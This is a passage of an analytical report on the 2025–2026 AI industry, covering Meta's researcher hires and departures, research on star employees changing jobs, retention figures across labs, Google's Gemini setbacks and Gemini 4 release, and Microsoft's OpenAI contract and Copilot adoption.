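The first departures came within weeks. In August 2025, Meta confirmed that Ethan Knight had left TBD Lab, according to The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025). Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal left the wider organization around the same time. The Financial Times reported that Zhao had threatened to return to OpenAI.

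Pang left Meta for OpenAI in February 2026, about seven months after joining. Yu announced his departure on August 14, after 14 months at Meta. His team had worked on Muse Spark and on Meta's new voice, image and video models. He said he would start a company to work on something important for humanity's future that few people were exploring, but did not say what.

Tulloch told colleagues on September 9 that he was leaving Meta, the day after it launched its Muse assistant. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person briefed on the matter who said he had delayed his departure until the launch. If that is right, Meta got the product it had hired him to help build, but little of his time afterward.

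Meta was still hiring in late August, when Luke Metz joined to work under Wang, according to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026). He had left OpenAI for Thinking Machines in 2024 and returned to OpenAI in early 2026, so joining Meta was his third move in about two years, and it is uncertain how long he will stay. Meta had hired much of a leading team, the founding group of Thinking Machines, one person at a time. By April 2026, five of the original group had gone to Meta, three to OpenAI and one to xAI, according to The Next Web (2026).

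The 11 researchers named in Zuckerberg's memo are a fairer test of retention than the best-known exits, because he listed them before anyone knew who would leave. The list doesn't include Pang and Tulloch, who joined later.

| Previous employer | Researchers named in the memo | Reported exits by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trapit Bansal, Shuchao Bi, Huiwen Chang, Ji Lin, Hongyu Ren, Jiahui Yu, Shengjia Zhao | Yu, August 2026 |
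| Google DeepMind | Jack Rae, Pei Sun | None |
| Anthropic | Joel Pobar | None |
| Sesame, a voice AI startup | Johan Schalkwyk | None |

So at most ten of the 11 were still at Meta in December. The number may be lower, because Meta doesn't publish a staff list and researchers can leave without announcing it. In its review of exits from Meta in August, 智东西 named no one else from the memo, but that is only weak evidence that the others stayed. Still, if no more than one or two left unannounced, Meta has kept much more of this group than the headlines about Yu and Tulloch suggest.

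### Do stars perform as well after they move?

The best-known study of this question, *Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008), followed star securities analysts on Wall Street, who study companies and advise investors on their shares. An analyst counted as a star if the magazine *Institutional Investor* ranked him or her among the best in the industry. An earlier version by Groysberg and Nanda describes the data as a panel of analysts at investment banks from 1988 to 1996, so the researchers could compare the same people before and after a move. A 2004 *Harvard Business Review* article by Groysberg, Nanda and Nitin Nohria gives the sample size as 1,052 stars at 78 banks.

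Stars who changed employers did worse immediately, and the effect lasted at least five years. In the 2004 article, their performance fell by about 20% on average, and 46% did poorly in the year after they moved. The results depended heavily on the kind of move.

| Kind of move | Change in performance |
|---|---|
| To a bank with weaker capabilities | Among the largest declines |
| Alone, without colleagues | Among the largest declines |
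| To a bank with similar capabilities | A decline lasting two years |
| To a bank with stronger capabilities | No significant decline |
| With members of the same team | No significant decline |

The likely reason is that a star analyst's performance depends partly on things a new bank can't duplicate: the old employer's junior staff, its internal data and the sales force that brings the analyst's work to clients.

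This may have been bad news for Meta. Its recruits left labs with leading models for one that had fallen behind, but Meta could offer as many chips as most of them had used before, so it is hard to say whether they went to a weaker employer. Each had a separate contract, but several of those from OpenAI had worked on the same models, so in effect Meta hired part of a team.

The drop could be larger or smaller at AI labs than at banks. An analyst puts his or her own name on a report, whereas hundreds of people contribute to a frontier model, so a researcher may depend even more on colleagues and the lab's software. But a researcher can also bring methods that the new lab has never used. The study measured the analysts' own performance, while Meta mostly cares about the performance of its whole lab. Even if Bansal were less productive at Meta than at OpenAI, Meta could still gain a great deal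 from what he already knew about training reasoning models.

Meta's experience with Virtue AI, a small AI security startup, suggests that hiring people who have worked together doesn't guarantee they will fit in at the new company. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* that Meta hired people from Virtue in June 2026 and let them go four months later because of clashing work styles. Although they already knew how to work with each other, they also had to work with the rest of Meta.

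### How many acquired employees leave?

*Predictable Exodus*, by the Wharton School management researcher J. Daniel Kim, compares workers who joined a company because it bought their high-tech startup with similar workers it hired directly. Kim used US census records that link workers to their employers. About 33% of the acquired workers left in the first year, compared with 12% of the direct hires.

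Kim's explanation is that acquired workers had not chosen their new employer. Many had joined a startup because they wanted to work at one, and those with the strongest preference for startups were the most likely to leave. They were also more likely to found their own companies, some of which competed with the buyer.

License-and-hire deals should do better on this measure, because the large company picks the people it wants and each of them can refuse. The first-year loss might be closer to Kim's 12% than to his 33%, though nobody has published a count for the AI deals. But Kim's data cover all kinds of employees at ordinary technology startups, few of whom could have raised a billion dollars for a new company, as a well-known AI researcher now can. David Silver, who led work on DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, raised $1.1 billion in his startup's first funding round.

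### Which labs keep their people?

Two companies that track careers through public information have published figures across the labs. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, uses its database of more than 650 million professionals. Its retention figures cover employees hired over the previous two years (Fortune, 2025). Zeki Data, a British firm, counted 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies in August 2026. It shared the results with Nolan (2026) for *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

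| Lab | Share of recent hires still there (SignalFire, 2025) | Hires for each departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 in 2025 |

SignalFire's figures predate Meta's campaign, so they describe the company Zuckerberg was trying to fix. They also include many kinds of engineers, and Meta employs far more engineers outside frontier AI than Anthropic does.

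Zeki's ratio is easy to misread because it rises when a lab grows. Imagine two labs with 1,000 researchers each, both of which lose 100 in a year. If one hires 200 people and the other 1,000, their ratios are 2 and 10, although they are equally good at keeping staff. With the growth rate *g* and the ratio *r*, it is possible to estimate the share of staff who leave:

departures / staff at the start of the year = g / (r − 1)

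Zeki reports that since 2022, research and engineering staff have grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI. If 2025 was an average year, the formula gives

Anthropic: 1.52 / (22 − 1) ≈ 7%

OpenAI: 0.97 / (5.7 − 1) ≈ 21%

These numbers are rough because actual growth in 2025 may have been quite different. But Anthropic would need to have grown about three times as fast as assumed to match OpenAI's rate, so its lead in retention is unlikely to be just a side effect of growth.

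Moves between labs also favor Anthropic. In SignalFire's data, OpenAI engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic engineers were to leave for OpenAI, and for DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to 1. Zeki found that 25% of people who had left DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Meta's second place suggests that its offers do attract people. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft were one reason for the departures, along with frustration over Google's position in the race and the appeal of stock in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public.

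### Are the offers worth the money?

Even the largest pay packages are small beside the cost of the computers. Meta expects to spend about $140 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, so a $1.5 billion package equals about four days of that spending. If Meta paid 50 researchers $75 million a year each, it would spend $3.75 billion. If a quarter of its capital spending, $35 billion, went to frontier AI, the hires would pay for themselves by making that equipment about 11% more productive. A lab would gain that much by being three weeks further ahead if methods improve sixfold a year, or about five weeks if they improve threefold.

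That is a low bar for people who can bring a lab a method it lacks. The calculation favors the hires, since Meta might have learned the same things a little later from published papers, and knowledge of one generation of models is worth less by the next. But the estimate would have to be far off for the pay to look unreasonable. Witman reports that Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, warned Wang in late 2025 that a bad model would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Meta has so much at stake in its data centers that saving money on the people who use them would make little sense.

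The stronger objections concern the offers' effect on the rest of the lab. According to OODA Loop, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match Meta's offers because doing so would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached. At Meta, the reported annual pay of AI engineers ranged from $186,000 to $3.2 million. A newcomer on $75 million would earn more than 20 times as much as the best-paid person in that range. This very likely caused some resentment, though it is hard to prove that anyone left Meta because of it. When Pengchuan Zhang, a research scientist at Meta, moved to OpenAI in February 2026, he said he was going there to work on robotics and models of the physical world.

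A sense of mission probably helps Anthropic keep its people, but they also have a financial reason to stay, as Meta's do. Anthropic's employees hold shares in a company whose revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. Their growing wealth made it easier for Amodei to refuse to match a rival's offer. The retention figures can't separate the two motives, but a fall in the value of the shares would test whether people stay for the mission.

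A strong sense of mission can also make researchers harder to manage. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic challenging their employers. In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned over fears that the company and its competitors were racing to build something they might be unable to control, and more money would hardly have changed that person's mind.

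Companies have few legal ways to keep the teams they assemble. California law let Meta hire seven people from OpenAI for its new lab, and it let OpenAI hire Pang from Meta a few months later. When researchers leave, a company can keep the training software, the records of failed experiments and the colleagues who learned from them. Yu and Tulloch left after Meta released the first Muse models, and Meta launched the larger Muse Wonder without them in October. They had presumably contributed to Muse Wonder before they left, so the models Meta builds in 2027 will be better evidence of how much the company learned from them.

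## Why did Google fall behind, catch up and slip again?

Google fell behind twice, for different reasons. In 2022 it had the technology for a chatbot but chose not to release one. It later caught up, and its Gemini 3 Pro held the record on Epoch's index for 23 days in late 2025. In 2026 Google promised a new flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, but never released it, apparently because the model wasn't good enough at programming. The second slip probably began during the recovery, when Google concentrated on chat and search while Anthropic and OpenAI trained their models to do a programmer's work.

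### The chatbots Google held back

Before ChatGPT, Google had two large AI labs. Google Brain, based in California, had developed the Transformer. DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, kept much of its independence. Both trained large language models with separate teams and software, so Google paid for much of the same work twice.

Neither lab got a chatbot to the public. Shazeer left Google after it declined to release the one he had built. *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026), an analysis in the chip industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, reports that DeepMind had another chatbot a year before ChatGPT, and that Google blocked it for fear of disrupting its main business. The source seems to be a former DeepMind employee who now runs OpenAI's coding agent, so he isn't neutral. Google also had a more respectable reason to wait, which was that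 chatbots at the time often made things up. Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, told staff in December 2022 that Google had more reputation to lose than a startup did.

By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and Google declared a "code red", an internal emergency, because people might start asking a chatbot their questions instead of using a search engine. In February 2023 Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, with an advertisement that contained a factual mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bard opened to the public in March, almost four months after ChatGPT, and most early reviewers found it weaker.

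In April 2023 Google merged the two labs into Google DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, became chief executive and Dean became chief scientist. Their main joint project was Gemini, a new family of models first released that December. Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who had stepped back from running the company in 2019, also returned to work on AI, as Heath describes in *Why Google's co-founder left retirement to work on AI*.

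Google then ran into trouble with a product it had released, Gemini's image generator. In February 2024, users found that it drew Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms from the Second World War. Google had tuned it to show a range of people but had not trained it to make exceptions where that would be historically inaccurate. Pichai called the results unacceptable, and Google switched off pictures of people for about six months. The episode, sometimes told as a story about politics, was also a failure of post-training. Google had added the tuning to avoid embarrassment but hadn't tested it well enough to catch these errors.

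### What changed in 2025

In December 2024, Pichai told employees that Google had "some work to do in 2025 to close the gap" on the Gemini app, according to Fortune (2024). He said winning more consumers for the app would be the company's biggest focus in 2025.

Google's models improved quickly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, debuted at the top of LMArena's chat leaderboard. Gemini 3 Pro followed on November 18 and took first place on Artificial Analysis' index, where 2.5 Pro had scored 60 and ranked behind models from five other companies. VentureBeat reported that it also led all of LMArena's main rankings, including the one for coding. Two weeks later, OpenAI declared a code red of its own. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was worried about Gemini's fast-growing audience as well as the benchmark results.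 OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, ending Google's lead after 23 days.

People usually give four reasons for Google's recovery: a single model team, better training, its own chips and Sergey Brin's involvement. The evidence is stronger for the first two.

The merger of the labs took about two years to pay off, which is plausible, since hundreds of researchers had to abandon their own software and agree on one model. Google took it further in October 2024 by moving the Gemini app's team into DeepMind. In Google's *The AI opportunity*, Pichai said this would improve feedback, get new models into the app faster and make post-training more efficient. In June 2025 he gave DeepMind's technology chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the new post of chief AI architect, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). His task was to get Gemini into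 the rest of Google's products. Google put Gemini 3 into Search the day it came out.

Google also changed how it trained its models. It released an experimental reasoning model in December 2024, just over three months after OpenAI's first one, and built reasoning into Gemini 2.5 from the start. Meta missed this step with Llama 4. When Gemini 3 came out, Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's technical leaders, credited improvements in both pre-training and post-training but didn't say what they were.

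Google trained Gemini 3 on its TPUs, and because it owns the chip design, it avoids paying much of Nvidia's profit margin. The TPUs made Google's recovery cheaper and perhaps larger, but something else must have started it, because Google also had TPUs in 2022, when it was behind.

Brin's part is the hardest to judge. In early 2025 he sent DeepMind's staff a memo about winning the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. He called 60 hours a week the best amount to work and complained that Google was building "nanny products", meaning products with too many filters and refusals. The Verge's *Google's cofounder tells AI staff to stop 'building nanny products'* published the memo in full. A founder can overrule cautious managers as few employees can, and releases sped up afterward. But Brin was just as involved in 2026, when Google slipped.

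### The flagship that never came out

Google was still close to the front in February 2026, when it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 1.6 points below the record on Epoch's index. Two months later Anthropic previewed a much stronger model, Claude Mythos. At a meeting that April, Brin urged hundreds of DeepMind employees to move faster, according to Cai's *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, a Reuters reconstruction based on seven people who know about Gemini's development. Google's managers knew by then that the competition was moving toward agentic coding, in which a model writes, runs and corrects programs on its own. Pichai listed it among the company's priorities in Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026).

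On May 19, at its yearly I/O conference, Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash, a fast model for coding and agent work. It also presented Omni, which makes and edits video, and a larger set of tools for Antigravity, its coding product (Latent Space, 2026). The flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, wasn't ready. Pichai said on stage that it would come the next month, and Google repeated the promise in a blog post. At the end of July, Siegler, a technology columnist, was still criticizing the company over that promise.

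Google did not release the model in June, and it missed another date in mid-July. It was taking extra time to improve the model's coding, according to a Bloomberg report summarized by Outlook Business, and Alphabet's shares fell nearly 3% on the news. On July 21 Google released three more small models instead: Gemini 3.6 Flash, the cheaper 3.5 Flash-Lite, and a version of Flash for finding security flaws, which 9to5Google said only governments and selected partners could use at first.

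Investors asked about the delay on the next day's earnings call. Pichai defended the company's overall position, as Reuters' *Pichai pushes back on claims Google is losing ground in AI race* (2026) reported. But he conceded that Google needed to improve in some areas, and The Decoder quoted him as saying that "coding and agentic coding is an example of that". He also said the next generation of frontier models would need much larger base models. According to the transcript in StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), Google had begun its most ambitious pre-training run yet, for Gemini 4, and would need that model to compete at the frontier.

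If Google needed Gemini 4 to compete, Gemini 3.5 Pro wasn't going to be enough. But Pichai said in the same call that 3.5 Pro was in testing, and a Google spokesperson repeated this in August. By then, Kan and colleagues had concluded that Google had "silently canceled" it. They cited an industry rumor that the model was roughly as good as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released the previous November. These analysts were very negative about Google, but the rumor fits what happened, because Google would have gained little from launching a flagship at the level its rivals had reached eight months earlier.

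Google could release models quickly. Between May 19 and early September it released Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, four updates to one line in less than four months. The Flash models went through the same approval process as Google's other models, so the four unnamed sources who told Cai that bureaucracy slowed Google's releases can be only partly right. Google lacked a large model that was good enough to approve.

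### How coding became the weak point

One DeepMind engineer told Nolan that the mistakes began in the summer of 2025, when Google was busy protecting its search traffic and trying to beat OpenAI at chat, and didn't prioritize Gemini's coding abilities. A DeepMind employee who had worked on model training gave nearly the same account in Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026). Both sources were anonymous and may be the same person, but their account matches Pichai's stated priorities for 2025, and Google acknowledged that its coding needed work.

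It was reasonable for Google to put search ahead of building a better programming assistant in 2025. Search and related advertising brought in more than $63 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 17% more than a year earlier. Kan and colleagues estimate that sales of Google's own Gemini models were running at $12 billion a year, or $3 billion a quarter. On those figures, search brought in about 21 times as much.

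The choice came to hurt Google because coding ability turned out to be useful for much more than programming. Anthropic built Cowork, a tool that organizes files and drafts documents for office workers, on the same technology as Claude Code. An agent that can write and run small programs can also clean up a spreadsheet or search a thousand contracts. A lab can also use a good coding agent in its own research. Brin seems to have recognized this, since one of Cai's sources says he pushed Google to put more resources into recursive self-improvement, where AI systems improve AI without human help.

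Google did have a coding product, Antigravity, which it released with Gemini 3 in November 2025. It gives an agent its own workspace, with direct access to the code editor, the command line and a browser (Fortune, 2025). By July 2026 it had 2.4 million weekly users, and Pichai said it had cut one Chrome project from two years to three months, though this was Google's own best example and the team had not yet finished. The number of users shows that people were willing to try the tool, which suggests that Google's main problem was the model.

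A weakness like this is slow to fix. Developers train a coding agent mostly through reinforcement learning on thousands of programming tasks, and the tasks, the tests and the computers the agents practice on all take months to build. The engineer who spoke to Nolan said Google took months to recognize the problem, and that the effort to catch up then became political.

### Whose chips are they?

The politics were partly about computing power. Two of Cai's sources said that a shortage of computing power and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders left fewer resources for areas such as coding. DeepMind and Google Cloud were also competing for TPUs. Cloud sells much of its capacity to outside customers, including some that compete with Gemini, above all Anthropic.

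Kan and colleagues consider this the central issue. They estimate that Google is selling Anthropic more than 20% of the TPUs it ships between July 2026 and the end of 2027, in addition to the hundreds of thousands it already rents to the company. If the share were the same every quarter, Anthropic would get about 400,000 H100-equivalents from Broadcom's shipments in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than half of what xAI had at the end of 2025. Google can't easily take back the chips it sells Anthropic. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, told an interviewer that supplying a competitor followed from being a "platform company".

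Pichai described the priorities differently, telling analysts in July that Google first sets aside the computing power it needs to develop AGI at the frontier, then provides for Search, YouTube and Cloud. He presented the chips rented from SpaceX mainly as a temporary way to serve very large cloud customers. Both accounts can be accurate, since DeepMind may get what the company judges it needs and still get less than it would if Google sold less to others.

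The timing suggests that TPU sales were not a main cause of the 2026 slip. Kan and colleagues estimate that sales were only about $1.2 billion in the second quarter, when Gemini 3.5 Pro was due. Alphabet expected most of the revenue in 2027. The older rental contracts could have contributed more to the slip. But DeepMind probably had a little under 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than Anthropic rented for all its purposes. A lab with that much computing power can train a coding agent if it makes coding its priority.

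Google also earns money when a rival does well, because its cloud platform offers Claude alongside Gemini. Kan and colleagues say that outside models like Claude made the platform's sales considerably stronger than Gemini's alone. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable source of income. This may have made the slip easier for Google to tolerate, though no one quoted in the reporting says so.

### Departures and the August reshuffle

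Google lost Shazeer and John Jumper in the same week in June. Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, went to Anthropic. A columnist at Fortune (2026) who had interviewed him several times doubted that he left for money, and thought it would be worse for Google if he left because he saw better science elsewhere. Kan and colleagues say that most of Gemini's best people in reinforcement learning had also left. If so, their departures would matter more than Shazeer's or Jumper's, because agentic coding depends on reinforcement learning.

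Half a dozen current and former DeepMind employees told Axios in July that poor morale was contributing to the delays. Some blamed the pressure of always being one step behind. Others blamed Google's April agreement to let the US military use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. More than 580 employees asked Pichai to reconsider that agreement. One engineer told Nolan of working 60-hour weeks "for quite a long time", which matched the hours Brin had recommended in early 2025.

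Google denied that morale was holding back its models. It said that a smaller share of its AI staff had left in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that more than 90% of people offered an AI job accepted. Those figures don't contradict the reports about senior people, because a company can lose a smaller share of its staff and still lose project leaders. But falling behind probably did more to lower morale than low morale did to cause the delay. The military agreement came about nine months after Google had neglected coding, and the June departures came when Gemini 3.5 Pro was already in trouble.

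Pichai and Hassabis announced on August 5, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026), that Hassabis would stop running DeepMind. He became DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and remained head of Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery business. Kavukcuoglu took over DeepMind as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, in charge of Gemini's models, its app and frontier research. In a note quoted in 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026), Hassabis said the models had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu "for a while".

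The same day, Dean left after 27 years to start Discovery Loop, which aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Pichai's memo mentioned only one other founder, Sanjay Ghemawat, a senior engineer who had worked with Dean for decades. Constantin (2026) noted in *Google DeepMind shakeup* that the startup's website also listed Vinyals and Quoc Le, a co-founder of Google Brain. Dean and Vinyals were Gemini's technical co-leads, so with Shazeer also gone, Kavukcuoglu was the only one of its top leaders remaining.

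Google said the two announcements were unconnected (Axios, *Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026). Alphabet is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and will supply its cloud computing, so the split doesn't look hostile. Dean told the New York Times that outside a public company, the team could make choices that weren't purely in the company's financial interest (Nolan, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, 2026). Alphabet's shares still fell 4% or 5%, and Rohan Anil, a former Google engineer, wrote that it was "so over" for the company.

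That reaction was probably too strong. Peers argued in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that the change at the top meant little because Kavukcuoglu already ran DeepMind from day to day. Five of Cai's sources agree that he had overseen model development for more than a year. Hassabis had handed most of that work to deputies soon after Gemini started in 2023. Putting Kavukcuoglu in charge couldn't by itself fix whatever had gone wrong with Gemini 3.5 Pro, since he was already overseeing the model's development when it went wrong.

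The reshuffle changed DeepMind's standing within Google. The lab no longer has its own chief executive, and its new head works in California, where he moved in 2025. At a staff meeting the next day, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu said that several nontechnical teams would move from DeepMind into the parent company. One of Cai's sources said senior people in Google Cloud expected Kavukcuoglu to be easier to deal with over TPUs. Google disputes that power is shifting from London to California, and told Nolan that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research freedom.

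Two days after the announcement, Kan and colleagues wrote that Google's chances of reaching the frontier again had "dropped to zero". They expected that Gemini 4 would not change this.

### Gemini 4

That forecast lasted less than two months. In September, Kavukcuoglu said Gemini 4 was close, according to The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model*. On September 30, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented the first version as a frontier model for coding, office work and defense against cyberattacks. Google said Argon had the best results of any model on some coding and office-work benchmarks and beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on several, according to *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026). At first, only a small group of security specialists could use it.

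Bloomberg reported the same day that some employees who had tested the model internally found it lacking. Google told Bloomberg this was inaccurate, and its head of Gemini products, Tulsee Doshi, said many employees relied on Argon for their hardest coding and research problems. Both groups surely exist in a company of Google's size. As Mills also points out, developers can train a model to do well on benchmarks, so Google's own results can't settle whether the skeptics were right.

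A second model, Carbon, came four weeks later. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, called it Google's strongest and especially good at cybersecurity and long tasks. Security specialists again got it first. On November 10 Google opened it to businesses, paying developers and subscribers to its AI Ultra plan, which starts at $100 a month in the United States. Developers paid $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and both prices were due to double on December 1, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*. On November 12 Google added Hydrogen, a cheaper model for everyday programming, which Rojas (2026), in *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen for everyday coding tasks*, describes as the workhorse below Carbon and Argon.

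In outside tests so far, Gemini 4 ranks among the strongest models but not first. Google doesn't seem to have regained the lead on Artificial Analysis' index that it took with Gemini 3. On Surge AI's tax benchmark, Argon was close to GPT-6 Astra but well behind the best Claude models. The gap to Claude is hard to dismiss even though Surge ran Argon at a lower setting, and Google says it built the model for this kind of long professional task.

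### Weighing the causes

The table sets out what was different at the three points in Google's record.

| | Late 2022: behind | November 2025: ahead | August 2026: behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Own TPUs | Own TPUs | Own TPUs, with growing sales to rivals |
| Gemini's developers | Two separate labs | One lab | One lab, losing senior people |
| Sergey Brin | Not involved day to day | Involved | Involved |
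| Newest flagship | None on sale | Just released | Six months old |
| What the leaders did best | Chat | Chat and reasoning | Coding agents |

The biggest change between the second and third columns is in the last row. Google had become very good at what mattered in 2025, but then coding came to matter more. Its models kept improving on Epoch's index, though more slowly than the record score. A weak position in coding is therefore the best single explanation for 2026. Google's engineers, its chief executive and the reported reason for the delay all support it.

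The abandoned flagship made the slip longer. Had Google started on a larger base model in early 2026, it might have had Gemini 4 by the summer. Mills counts nearly a year between Gemini 3 and Gemini 4. Pichai told analysts on July 22 that the pre-training run for Gemini 4 had begun, and Google showed the first model 70 days later. A rough calculation shows how much training fits into such a period. With 500,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of DeepMind's likely share at the end of 2025, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a run of 10^27 operations takes

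10^27 / (500,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 5 million seconds ≈ 58 days

That is ten times the 10^26 operations that Anthropic stayed below for most of its 2026 models. Google hasn't published the size of its run. The run must have left time for post-training, so it was probably smaller than this or had started well before Pichai mentioned it. Either way, DeepMind seems to have had enough chips for a much larger model months earlier. Scarce computing power may have limited the experiments that come before such a run, and it clearly intensified the arguments about priorities, but the priorities themselves are a better explanation.

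Gemini 4 makes it unlikely that Dean, Vinyals and Le left because they thought the model was hopeless, which is what Kan and colleagues had inferred. It doesn't show that their departures were harmless, though, because they left eight weeks before Argon appeared, when much of the work on it must have been under way.

Caution was probably decisive in 2022, when Google had working chatbots but did not release them. It set Google back much less in 2026. Google gave security specialists access to Gemini 4 before the public and took part in the US government's voluntary pre-release testing. About six weeks passed between the first preview of Argon and Carbon's release to paying customers. Gemini 3.5 Pro was already three months late at the time of that preview.

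## Why has Microsoft's hold on office software not made Copilot the leading AI assistant?

Microsoft could sell OpenAI's models, while Google had to wait for its own researchers to produce a good enough one. Microsoft also already had the customers, because much of the world's office work happens in Word, Excel and Outlook. Yet by October 2026 only about 6% of its business Office subscriptions came with Microsoft 365 Copilot, the paid AI assistant that works inside those programs. Until at least mid-2025, Copilot wasn't good enough at the work people do in Excel and PowerPoint. Microsoft had built it around OpenAI's models alone, and its contract with OpenAI had held back Microsoft's own lab. The number of Copilot users more than doubled in 2026, after Microsoft began paying for Anthropic's models as well.

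### What the OpenAI contract gave and took away

Under the partnership that began in 2019, Microsoft gave OpenAI money and cloud computing in return for a license to OpenAI's models and, later, 20% of OpenAI's revenue. The license gave Microsoft a head start over companies that had to train their own models. GitHub Copilot, its programming assistant, which used an OpenAI model, came out in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, and two days later Microsoft announced a Copilot for Office.

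The contract also let OpenAI's board alone declare that the company had reached AGI. Microsoft would then keep the models it already had but could lose access to later ones, as TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* explains. The same could happen if OpenAI's technology was found capable of earning a set amount of profit, even if it had not yet earned it, though Microsoft had to approve how this was calculated, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*.

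The same article cites a Wall Street Journal report that the contract barred Microsoft from developing its own AGI until 2030. The contract also capped the computing power Microsoft could use to train a model. Mustafa Suleyman, who has run Microsoft's AI unit since the Inflection deal in 2024, called this "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's size (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*). Microsoft therefore focused on supplying computing power, refining OpenAI's models and building small models of its own, according to Storyboard18 (2025).

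The two companies have since revised the contract twice.

| | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's own AGI research | Barred, reportedly until 2030 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models | Exclusive, but at risk once OpenAI declared AGI | Through 2032, even after AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Where OpenAI can sell | Mostly on Azure | Developer access only on Azure, other products on any cloud | Any cloud, but usually on Azure first |
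| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | 20% of revenue | Until independent experts confirm AGI | 20% through 2030, up to a cap |

In the October agreement (OpenAI, 2025), Microsoft accepted OpenAI's plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. Microsoft held a stake of about 27%, then worth about $135 billion. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. If Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to build AGI, a compute limit still applies, but it is far above what the leading models needed at the time.

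OpenAI reopened the contract within months because it wanted to sell through Amazon's cloud. Microsoft feared that this would break the Azure agreement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Microsoft gave up exclusivity and stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue under the amendment announced on April 27 (Microsoft and OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI still pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, but those payments are now capped, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm of independent analysts, thought the partnership's benefits to Microsoft had lately become much less clear. Microsoft kept the right to use OpenAI's models for another six years, which is what Copilot needs most.

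### A lab that started late

In August 2025, Microsoft's lab released MAI-1-preview, its first large language model trained entirely in-house. According to *Microsoft trained MAI-1 on 15,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs* (Çelebi, 2025), the lab used about 15,000 H100 chips to train the model, which ranked 13th on LMArena. At 40% of their top speed, those chips would need more than six months for a run of 10^26 operations. xAI had used several times as many chips for Grok 3 half a year earlier. The contract's exact cap isn't public, so it is unclear whether the cap kept the run small or Microsoft preferred to use its chips for OpenAI and its cloud customers.

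Suleyman announced a "superintelligence" team in November 2025, a week after the contract changed. He said it would take several years before Microsoft was fully on the path to the frontier. Karén Simonyan, who had come with him from Inflection, became the team's chief scientist.

The contract only partly explains why Microsoft lacked a leading model of its own. The October agreement also gives Microsoft rights to the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models, until 2030 or until the experts confirm AGI. Meta paid researchers enormous sums partly to learn what they knew about such methods. Microsoft had a legal right to much of this knowledge and still had no leading model a year later. Written methods may be of limited use without people who have applied them, or Microsoft may have seen little point in spending billions of dollars to duplicate a model it could already run.

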